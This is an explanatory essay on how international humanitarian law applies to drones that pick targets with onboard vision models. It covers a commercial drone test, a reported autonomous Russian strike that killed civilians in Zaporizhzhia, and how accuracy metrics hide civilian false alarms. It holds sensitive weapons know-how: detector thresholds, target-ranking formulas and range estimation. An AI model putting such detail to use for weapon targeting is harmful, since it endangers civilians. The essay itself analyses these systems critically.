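# Distinction and proportionality in autonomous targeting: what classifiers trained on synthetic images can and cannot tell apart

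## What do distinction and proportionality require, and which weapons are at issue?

In autonomous targeting, software chooses what a weapon strikes, in place of a person. Narrow forms are decades old. Most navies have guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it on their own. A newer form is the small drone with a camera, a computer and a vision model, which can keep finding targets after jamming has cut its radio link. Developers train these models on pictures, but pictures of enemy equipment are scarce, so some developers add computer-generated ones.

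International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, applies to these drones as it does to any other weapon. Its two most relevant rules are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A vision model only labels part of an image, and how much that label helps an attacker satisfy either rule depends on details of the law and of the models.

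### The treaty rules

The fullest written version of both rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and applies to international armed conflicts, chiefly wars between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law, publishes an edition titled *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. Article 48 contains the basic rule that the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

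Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and those using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An attacker can therefore violate Article 51 without wanting to hit civilians. Suppose a drone strikes whatever its model labels as a truck. That may be lawful in a desert where the only trucks belong to the enemy, but in a town full of delivery trucks it is hard to see how the attack is directed at a specific military objective, even if the label is accurate.

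The same article, at 51(5)(b), lists disproportionate attacks as a further type of indiscriminate attack. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so an attack that happens to kill nobody can still be unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review that defends autonomous weapons, points out that commanders may attack knowing that civilians will be harmed, provided that the target is military, they have reduced the harm as far as possible and the harm is proportionate to the military gain. But it is unlawful to aim at civilians, however great the military advantage.

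Article 57, on precautions in attack, sets out steps for applying both rules. In the text from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the main duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody can call back a drone that has lost its radio link, so either its software must detect a change in circumstances or the people who launch it must allow for one beforehand.

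"Feasible" is weaker than "possible". *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) explains that lawyers typically read it as practicable in light of both humanitarian and military considerations, so an attacker may take some account of delay, cost and danger to its own troops. Wolf also argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake could put a civilian under attack, from deciding which classes of object are lawful targets to choosing the features by which the attacker recognises them. In his example, analysts carefully and correctly judge a factory to be a military objective, but pilots attack from so high up that they hit a similar civilian factory instead. The analysts' care would not protect civilians if the law let the attacker identify targets carelessly. Wolf writes about systems that advise human operators, but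 if his reading is right, the same duty would seem to cover the choice of a drone's target classes and training images.

Article 50(1) of the Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when it is unclear whether they are one. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. If an object normally serves civilian purposes, as a house or a school does, an attacker in doubt must presume that it is not contributing to military action. This presumption seems to cover a delivery van but not a tank. Neither article specifies numerically how much doubt triggers its rule, whereas a vision model uses a numerical cut-off.

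Several military powers never joined the treaty. The list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but did not ratify. India, Israel and Türkiye are not on the list. Russia, Ukraine, China, France and the United Kingdom are parties. Customary law binds the states outside the treaty. It consists of rules that arise from practices states generally follow as a matter of legal obligation. According to the ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), distinction, proportionality and precautions are all customary rules, in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

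The doubt rule has been more contested. In the 2016 version of its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, found that the 2023 version reversed this position. Decision-makers must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department's official release, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, described this as a legal duty. As of 2023, the United States, the most heavily armed state outside the Protocol, therefore accepted a presumption close to the one in the treaty.

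### Lawful targets and protected people

Members of the armed forces are combatants under Article 43(2), and an enemy may attack them because of that membership, whether or not they are fighting at the time. In a civil war, where the legal category of combatant does not strictly exist, the ICRC's online casebook calls the corresponding group "fighters". Combatants usually wear uniforms, but their status does not depend on wearing one. In situations where a combatant cannot distinguish himself from civilians, Article 44(3) lets him keep his status so long as he carries his arms openly during an engagement and while visibly deploying for one.

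Everyone else is a civilian, and civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who fires on a patrol is a lawful target while he does it, but not for the rest of the war. The Protocol does not define "direct part", and lawyers have argued over the phrase ever since.

Some members of the armed forces are also protected. Article 43(2) excludes medical personnel and chaplains from the category of combatants. Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are in the enemy's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection applies whenever an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, that a person is *hors de combat*, so failing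 to notice is not automatically an excuse. People carrying weapons may also be protected. Under Article 65, civilian civil defence workers such as rescuers and firefighters may carry light arms to keep order or defend themselves without losing their protection.

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A hill or a bridge may qualify by its location, and a building by its purpose if the enemy intends to turn it into a barracks. A civilian van requisitioned by soldiers to carry ammunition qualifies by its use, and only while that use (or the intention of it) lasts. These differences matter a lot to anyone building a vision model,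 because a tank's shape is good evidence of its legal character, while a van carrying ammunition may look identical from above to one carrying bread. Even a military shape is not conclusive, since Article 21 protects medical vehicles and an army may well build its ambulances on the same chassis as its trucks.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats the destruction of enemy equipment in wars between regular armies as a fairly simple matter of object recognition, since attacking a tank or a jet fighter is usually permissible. The article acknowledges that an autonomous anti-tank weapon might mistakenly strike civilian construction vehicles in an area where they are working, but argues that this risk may put a particular use of the weapon in breach of distinction without making the weapon itself unlawful. Even use in such an area may be lawful, it argues, if destroying the enemy's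 armour there is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. This reasoning seems legally sound, but it assumes that a reliable weapon's mistakes will be fairly predictable. The article's examples include missiles that home in on radio emissions and anti-tank weapons that locate armour by radar. Only testing can show whether the assumption also holds for a camera and a model trained partly on synthetic images.

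### Four kinds of system

Public debate tends to use "AI targeting" for quite different kinds of software. The most limited is terminal guidance, or last-mile autonomy, in which an operator picks out a target on the video feed and the software steers the drone to it over the final stretch. Target recognition software finds objects in the camera's picture and assigns them to target classes. In an advisory role, it marks those objects on the operator's screen, and the operator decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It may contain the same recognition software as the advisory system, but nobody reviews the result before the strike.

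That definition follows US policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The Pentagon's directive sorts weapons mainly by the role of the human operator, and hardly at all by technological sophistication. Terminal guidance therefore falls in a separate, "semi-autonomous" category, because the weapon engages only what an operator has selected. Another category covers human-supervised weapons, which choose their own targets while an operator watches and can halt the engagement. The primer adds that international forums have no agreed definition, and Tan (2026) likewise describes a failure to agree on one in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. One view nonetheless predominates, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* finds variations of the same definition in the work of the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human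 Rights Watch. It notes that this definition is broad enough to include anti-radiation missiles and the naval guns mentioned above.

An autonomous weapon thus need not use AI, and a military drone need not be autonomous, as the news outlet Anews notes in a report on the treaty talks. According to the same report, the definition also means that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where, which matters for the law.

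Terminal guidance, target recognition and autonomous weapons can all rely on onboard vision, but intelligence systems that nominate targets from data do not. The best-known example of such a system is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Wolf uses it as an illustration, citing an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, but notes that the article's factual basis is disputed. According to the article, Lavender analysed large data sets on Gaza's residents and rated most of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It proposed everyone above a threshold as a target, and the operator checked only whether the person was male. Its errors, whatever their true rate, came from records about individuals, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a drone's camera mistakes a tractor for a tank.

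### Detectors and synthetic images

The vision model in such a drone is typically a detector. For each object it finds in an image, a detector draws a box, names a class such as "tank" or "truck", and attaches a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1. Whoever configures the system sets a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a box labelled "tank" with a score of 0.7 counts as a target, and one with a score of 0.5 does not. The score is a by-product of training, and without further checks it is not a dependable estimate of the probability that the label is correct. It also does not measure the probability that an attack would be lawful.

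A detector learns its classes from thousands of images in which someone has marked and named the objects. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the boxes it draws match the marks. A synthetic image is a training image that no sensor captured as a whole. The developer may render a three-dimensional computer model of a tank in a virtual forest, paste a cut-out of a tank into a real aerial photograph, or have a generative model produce the scene. Rendering and pasting let the developer produce any angle or weather, and the developer knows exactly where the tank is, so nobody has to mark it by hand. But the detector may come to depend on peculiarities of the artificial images, such as edges that are too clean, and perform worse on real ones. Engineers call this loss of performance the synthetic-to-real gap.

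A detector can raise a false alarm, by reporting something as a target when it is not one, or miss a real target. Raising the detection threshold usually produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Wolf describes the same tradeoff in legal terms, writing that stricter standards to keep civilians from being misclassified cause more actual targets to be missed, a military disadvantage that an attacker will weigh.

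These engineering terms fit the law only loosely. A detector that labels a boulder as a tank has raised a false alarm, and the drone wastes its warhead. Labelling a tractor as a tank may count as the same error in the test statistics, but there may be a farmer in the seat. Some mistakes never enter the statistics. Wolf distinguishes a classifier malfunctioning from someone choosing features that civilians or civilian objects also display. If the target class is simply "truck", a detector that reports a grocer's truck is working as designed. The fault lies with whoever chose trucks as targets, and a test on labelled photographs will score the detection as correct.

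### Recognising, establishing status, weighing harm

A drone above a village road might film a green truck, two men standing next to it and a house ten metres away. Getting from that picture to a lawful strike involves three separate tasks, which arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse.

Detectors are built to recognise a vehicle's type from its appearance, and an engineer can test them with labelled photographs. Whether an attacker may lawfully target the two men depends on their membership and conduct, which a single frame may not reveal. They may be soldiers, army medics, civilians whom the army has hired to drive, or soldiers who are trying to surrender. To weigh the harm, the attacker must estimate who is inside the house, what the warhead would do to it, and how much destroying this truck would help the attacker's operation. A detector whose only classes are military vehicles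 will return nothing about the house, even when it labels the truck correctly.

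## How does a drone choose a target with an onboard model?

A drone's software first detects a truck and draws a box around it in the image. It must then work out where the truck is, compare it with other candidates, steer the drone towards it, and find it again if trees or smoke hide it on the way. Each of these later steps can add errors that the detector's test scores don't measure.

Armies publish little about how their drones choose targets, but *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a post by the Swedish software company Scaleout, describes a drone that the company tested in the snow at Karlskoga, at −18 °C. The drone did all its computing on board and needed no network connection. Its detector looked for three types of military vehicle: mobile missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. Companies write such posts to attract customers, so the figures deserve some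 caution, but the description is detailed enough to show where errors can enter.

### From camera frame to box

The software processes 30 frames a second. For each frame, the detector outputs boxes, classes and scores, along with the time. Scaleout used YOLOv8 Nano, a small version of a popular detector, on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer made by Nvidia.

Fog, snow and motion blur can cause errors by making a vehicle harder to separate from its background. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog caused problems for its detection models but does not report how many vehicles they missed.

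A detector whose only classes are the three military types has no label for a milk lorry. It can only ignore the lorry or report it as a launcher, a command vehicle or a radar vehicle. It could plausibly make this mistake, because armies often mount radars and command posts on ordinary truck chassis.

Repeated detections offer limited protection against misidentification, because thirty detections in one second all show the same vehicle in the same light and from almost the same angle. Whatever made the detector mistake a lorry for a launcher in one frame will probably still be present in the next.

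### Small models and distant targets

A drone in flight has little time to process each frame. At about 20 metres a second, the speed Scaleout gives, it travels 60 centimetres in the 30 milliseconds its software takes to process one. A larger model that took 300 milliseconds could process only about three frames a second, and the drone would travel six metres before it could act on each one. On a battery-powered drone, a bigger computer also adds weight and uses energy needed for flight.

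Cost matters too, since the drone will probably not come back. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that around the end of 2024 Ukrainian firms preferred to train small models on small data sets. These models run quickly on cheap chips, and the firms can retrain them when conditions change. But a model with narrow training may fail in a new place. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city.

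The same limits favour low-resolution images. Doubling an image's height and width gives the model four times as many pixels to process, and roughly four times as much work. Developers therefore often shrink the camera's picture before the detector receives it, which removes detail, and distance removes more. In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, an object's width in the image is

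pixels = f × real width / distance

where f is a constant that depends on the lens and the size of the image. An object twice as far away is half as wide in the image and covers a quarter of the area. Suppose a detector receives images 640 pixels wide from a camera with a fairly narrow 30-degree view. The constant f is then about 1,190, which gives these widths:

| Distance | Vehicle 7 m long, seen from the side | Person 0.5 m wide |
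|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 84 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 500 m | 17 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 1 km | 8 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 2 km | 4 pixels | 0.3 pixels |

A 90-degree view would let the drone search more ground at once but cut all these figures to about a quarter. At 500 metres, even the narrower camera shows a person as about one pixel and a one-metre-wide red cross as just over two. The detector may still recognise the vehicle, but the image has lost almost all the detail that could identify it as an ambulance.

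CSIS reports that recognition ranges in Ukraine have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. Systems that work at 2 km presumably have longer lenses or higher-resolution images than the camera in the table. It is also unclear whether "recognition" at that distance means telling an army truck from a farmer's or only locking on to something shaped like a vehicle, which takes less detail.

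### From box to position

A bounding box gives the direction of a vehicle but not its distance. Scaleout's drone has no depth sensor, so its software uses the pinhole formula to calculate the distance from the vehicle's apparent size and real size. It takes the real size from stored information about the vehicle's class.

A wrong class can therefore produce a wrong position. Suppose the software assumes launchers are 12 metres long, and the detector labels an 8-metre lorry as a launcher. If the lorry is 400 metres away, the software will place it at 600 metres. A real launcher at an angle to the camera looks shorter than it is, so software that ignores the angle would also place it too far away.

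Scaleout lists other sources of error, including drift in the drone's GPS position and bounding boxes that shift slightly from frame to frame. The error grows with distance and in poor light. In field tests, estimates from single frames were off by 0.5% to 5%. If those are percentages of the distance to the target, a 5% error at 400 metres would be 20 metres. The software averages successive estimates, giving more weight to higher-confidence detections. Scaleout reports that the result came within 1 to 2 metres of the target's true position.

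That is accurate enough for steering, but averaging only removes errors that vary from one frame to the next. If the stored length is wrong, every estimate is wrong in the same direction. An accurate position also doesn't confirm the class. The drone could locate a milk lorry about as long as a launcher to within a metre or two and still misclassify it as a launcher. The GPS drift suggests that the drone used satellite navigation for at least part of the test. An enemy can jam those signals as well, so the drone may be less accurate at a front line than it was at Karlskoga.

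### Ranking, pursuit and loss

When the detector finds several objects, Scaleout's software scores each one and sends the drone after the one with the highest score. The company does not publish the formula. It mentions class, confidence and the number of sightings as factors, but not nearby civilians, and says users can change the criteria for each mission.

Ranking targets can magnify a detector's mistakes. Suppose a drone scores each object by multiplying the military value of its class by the detector's confidence. A possible launcher with a value of 10 and a confidence of 0.5 scores 5, while a command vehicle with a value of 5 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 4.5. The drone attacks the possible launcher, even though the detector's confidence is lower. A commander might defend that choice, but the formula allows attacks on weaker evidence when the class is more valuable. Raising the score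 for repeated sightings has a similar drawback, because a parked lorry that the detector keeps mistaking for a launcher will collect more sightings than a real launcher that appears once between trees.

The ranking also changes during the flight. If a higher-scoring vehicle comes into view, the drone can switch to it without an operator's approval. When a radio link is available, Scaleout's drones share their detections with one another and with the ground station, so a false alarm from one drone may appear on another's list.

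Targets often disappear from view. When that happens, Scaleout's software keeps the target's last estimated position in memory, with the time and confidence of the last detection, and flies the drone there while the detector keeps searching. Once a detection exceeds a confidence threshold, the drone resumes its pursuit, but it may have found a different vehicle. A truck moving at 15 metres a second can travel 300 metres in 20 seconds, and if another truck has meanwhile stopped near the remembered position, the detector may give it the same label. Even if it is the same truck, its crew may have climbed out with their hands up, or a bus may have pulled in behind it, and a detector with three vehicle classes will register neither.

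In the final approach, a control loop corrects the drone's course 30 to 50 times a second. This keeps the drone on a moving target, but it cannot correct an earlier mistake about what the target is. The drone also needs a clear path, and Scaleout's post mentions no way to avoid obstacles.

Customers can use these stages separately, so the same drone can be an advisory system or, if it approaches its highest-ranked detection without anyone's approval, an autonomous weapon. Scaleout presents this flexibility as an advantage because customers can match the level of autonomy to their rules of engagement, but the weapon's legal category may therefore depend on how the customer configures it.

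### What the Swedish demonstrations tested

Scaleout's test is reasonable evidence that a single small drone with an inexpensive computer can carry out the whole sequence in bad weather, with no operator involved in the pursuit. It is much weaker evidence that the drone would choose the right targets. The post reports no false-alarm rate, miss rate, number of flights or trial among civilian vehicles. On a range where every vehicle was a target, a detector could do very well without being able to tell targets from other vehicles.

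Scaleout expects snow, camouflage and new types of target to degrade any fixed model. Its answer is to retrain models on data that military units collect in the field, and it has also partnered with the French company AI Verse on synthetic data, as Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports. Its software can send new versions to whole groups of drones automatically, and Hellander envisages several versions in one day. Such frequent updates could help drones keep up with the enemy, but they could also leave a drone running a different model from the one that was tested.

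A similar Swedish demonstration took place in January 2026 as part of ALMA, a programme led by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap loitering munition (a drone that circles while it searches for something to attack). According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Scaleout's software found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, and flew the drone to it to drop an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* adds that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320 seconds. People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

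Tom's Hardware describes the BAE demonstration and the test in Scaleout's post as separate, although both took place in Karlskoga in winter. An armoured engineering vehicle is also not among the three target types in the post, so the accuracy figures from one should not be attached to the other. TechRadar notes that the ALMA drone kept its radio connection throughout. It apparently did not need the link, but the demonstration did not show what would happen if the link failed and the software then made a mistake.

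### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian fixed-wing drone, a Molniya, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, operators launched the drone with about five others towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. They had no radio link to the drone. As it approached, its software chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks.

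The drone did not reach them because it failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. It struck the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

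Ukrainian officers and drone specialists concluded that nobody was steering the drones because they carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group transmitted radio signals. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, published in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, notes that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone selects its own targets, because it might be following a programmed route. The software is better evidence. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in Russian drones, and because the Russians had not encrypted the data, specialists could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code that specified what to recognise and attack.

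The summaries differ on which drones these computers came from. In Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), Ukrainian officials say the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck the city. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also refers to modules from this attack, along with others from intact test drones. But The Insider places the computers in the wreckage of other drones, and Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article. The conclusion that this drone chose its own target may therefore rest partly on what investigators found in similar ones. The evidence also comes mainly from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the photographs was its product.

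Rzeczpospolita quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, describing the system as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. He may have meant that its developers used synthetic images, but the remark is too vague to show how much of the training was synthetic or how well it worked.

None of these accounts suggests that the software mistook something else for a propane tank. People chose a petrol station as the objective and propane tanks as what the drone should look for, and the drone hit a building on the way. Even with a detector that never mislabelled a tank, the drone would have had the same target and could have hit the same building. Better navigation might have saved the three people who died, but it would have taken the drone to containers of flammable gas next to an apartment block, where the explosion could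 well have killed others.

A petrol station normally serves civilians, so when there is doubt it is presumed to be a civilian object. It could become a military objective if the army used it for fuel, but the published accounts mention no such use. Even if the army had used it, the attacker would have had to consider the people living next door. The drone's camera could not show whether the station was a military objective, because a propane tank looks the same whether soldiers or civilians buy the gas.

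The drone described in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) apparently matched shapes to a class that its developers had already marked for attack. Analysts cited in the article warn that such strikes leave machines to interpret the laws of war, but if anyone made a legal judgement, they seem to have done so before the launch. A drone that also detected people and turned away from them might have done less harm. Nothing suggests that those who sent drones to a petrol station in a residential area wanted that function.

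### Was the drone fully autonomous?

Meduza describes the drone as guided entirely by AI. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this depended on the findings being correct. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that the strike was a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting, because people selected the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point.

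Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software did something close to terminal guidance, but if it was one of the tanks, the software selected it. Hindustan Times takes the latter view, reporting that nobody designated a target before the launch and that the drone had to look for an object of a familiar class once it reached the area. This seems the better reading of the US definition, since no operator had picked out a particular object for the drone to follow. The answer affects which policy category the weapon belongs to, but it matters less for responsibility for the deaths, because people decided to attack a petrol station either way.

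McAuliffe regards another Russian drone, the V2U, as more advanced. Russia reportedly began using it in early 2025, and examples recovered later that year had no external communications equipment. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, citing the V2U's onboard computer, its behaviour and its lack of communications parts. The drones flew through jamming, selected targets independently and coordinated with each other using visual markings. Behaviour is useful evidence, but from the ground it may be hard to tell whether a drone selected its target or followed a stored route to it.

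CSIS also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, which seems inconsistent with Bondar's description of the Zaporizhzhia deaths as the first documented case. The earlier casualties may have been injuries, or investigators may have had less evidence that the software chose the target.

Ukraine has tested autonomous weapons too. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones that select their own targets had struck fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea without killing civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers an unconfirmed report that in an earlier test, around mid-2024, drones in a so-called Terminator mode killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. McAuliffe notes that these drones were reportedly pre-programmed, so it is unclear whether they chose whom to attack.

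### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the AI guidance now in use on both sides is only terminal guidance, which steers the drone to a target the operator has already chosen, even if jamming cuts the link. In November 2025, for example, a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator but still struck the selected target, probably a Russian tank.

Ukraine's defence ministry tested seven manufacturers' systems for this task in September 2026. Its release, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, sets out the conditions. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

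Two hits in three attempts is a fairly low bar. If attempts are independent, a system that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has about a 78% chance. A quick common test is a sensible way for the ministry to decide which systems to buy. But the test measured whether a drone could hit a vehicle that the testers had provided, and the published conditions mention no civilian traffic that might draw the drone's lock away from the target.

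The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, and a count of successes can rise simply because more drones carry the equipment. CSIS earlier estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It adds that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may be accurate enough against a tank in a field but less so beside an apartment block. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module from $150, claims an improvement of two to five times. All these figures count hits on intended targets, so they don't show how often the intended target was civilian.

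The ministry stresses that a human still decides on each strike. The operator can therefore use information that the detector lacks, such as a report from nearby troops or the sight of a family getting into a van. But an operator who designates a target from 500 metres through a poor video link may see little more than the software does. After the operator designates the target, the lock can shift to a similar vehicle beside it, and if the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack when somebody walks into view.

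Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether a human made the decision. As Hindustan Times observes, a drone with terminal guidance and one that chooses its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in software and in what the operator did. Investigators could examine the Russian code because it was unencrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs to stop the enemy from copying it.

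## How are false alarms against civilians measured?

To measure how often a detector mistakes a civilian object for a target, testers have to show it both civilian and military objects and count the errors on each separately. Strike counts don't measure this rate. Most standard accuracy figures combine the two kinds of error, and some can be very high even for a detector that would be dangerous in a town.

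### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that compares what each object in a test really was with what the model reported. The simplest version has four cells. For a detector of military vehicles, they count the military vehicles it reported (true positives), the military vehicles it missed (false negatives), the other objects it reported as military vehicles (false positives, or false alarms) and the other objects it correctly ignored (true negatives). Testers use these counts to calculate several ratios:

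precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

civilian false-alarm rate = civilian objects reported as targets / all civilian objects in the test

The first two ratios are not enough to calculate the last. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026), a study of software that estimates the distance to a car from its number plate, illustrates why. In 3,263 video frames, the software found the plate and identified the issuing state in 2,640, made an error in 158 and missed a plate in 270. The other 195 frames contained no plate, and the software reported none. Its precision was 94.3% and recall 90.7%.

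Those are good figures, but they don't measure how often the software reports a plate that isn't there. The study counts a misplaced box or a wrong state as a false positive, and a box on a frame without a plate would also count. The software could therefore have reported a plate in none of the 353 empty frames, if all 158 errors were misplaced boxes or wrong states, or in 158 of them (45%), if all the errors were on empty frames. A vehicle detector with the same precision could likewise be harmless or dangerous around civilian traffic.

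A larger matrix has a row and a column for every class, so it shows which objects the model confuses with which. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) gives one for ten types of vehicle, nine military and one a bulldozer. (Synthetic aperture radar is a kind of imaging radar, unrelated to synthetic images.) The model labelled two scout cars and two armoured personnel carriers as self-propelled guns. Those errors would hardly matter for distinction, since all these vehicles are military. Labelling a bulldozer as a tank would matter far more, but it would lower overall accuracy by the same amount as mislabelling a scout car.

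*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found four different definitions of "false-alarm rate" in the cybersecurity literature, including one that measures misses. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), which covers systems for detecting drones, defines it as the share of all alarms that are false. This is one minus precision, and it can be many times higher than the rate per civilian object.

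When testers can't count all the objects that a detector might mistake for a target, because almost any rock or shadow could be one, they count false alarms per square kilometre or per hour of searching. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) does this for software that searches for unexploded munitions on runways. Its 21 test layouts, each about 4,270 square metres, add up to only 0.09 square kilometres, so one false alarm in the whole test would equal about 11 per square kilometre. The rate per area also depends heavily on where it is measured, so a figure from empty steppe is little help in predicting the rate in a supermarket car park.

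### Mean average precision

The figure developers quote most often for a detector is mean average precision, or mAP. To calculate it, a tester first decides how closely the model's box must fit the true box to count as correct. A common rule is that the overlap must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The tester then starts with the highest-scoring boxes and lowers the confidence threshold step by step. Recall rises as more real objects are included, and precision usually falls as more errors are included. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

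mAP is a reasonable way to compare two detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. But a drone operates at a single threshold, and mAP does not measure how the detector performs at that threshold. False alarms that score lower than every real target have no effect on average precision. A detector could therefore report thousands of tractors as tanks with scores around 0.3 and still achieve perfect average precision, provided that every real tank scored higher. If a commander worried about missing tanks then set the threshold at 0.25, the system would treat all those tractors as targets.

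Averaging over classes hides errors too. If nine classes have an average precision of 0.95 and "military truck" has 0.50, the mean is still 0.905. Military trucks are probably the class that looks most like civilian traffic, so the weakest result could be the one that matters most for civilians. A detector that constantly confuses two models of tank will also have a much lower mAP, even though this mistake has little legal importance.

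Precision also depends on the mix of objects in the test set, so a high score can hide false alarms against civilians. Suppose a detector reports 90% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones as targets. In a test with 1,000 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, it would report 900 real targets and 5 false ones, a precision of 99.4%. In a test with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, the same detector would report 18 real targets and 98 false ones, a precision of 16%. Precision is higher in the first test because there are few civilian vehicles for the detector to misidentify.

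### When targets are rare

Even a much better detector has this problem. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military, and the detector has a recall of 90% and raises a false alarm on 1% of civilian vehicles. On average, it will report 18 military vehicles and 9.8 civilian ones, so about a third of its reports will be wrong. The table shows the effect of changing only the number of military vehicles.

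| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Real targets reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 20 | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.95 | 31% |

The number of endangered civilian vehicles barely changes, but the real targets become scarce among them. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of vehicles that are military), r is recall and f is the civilian false-alarm rate, then

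precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

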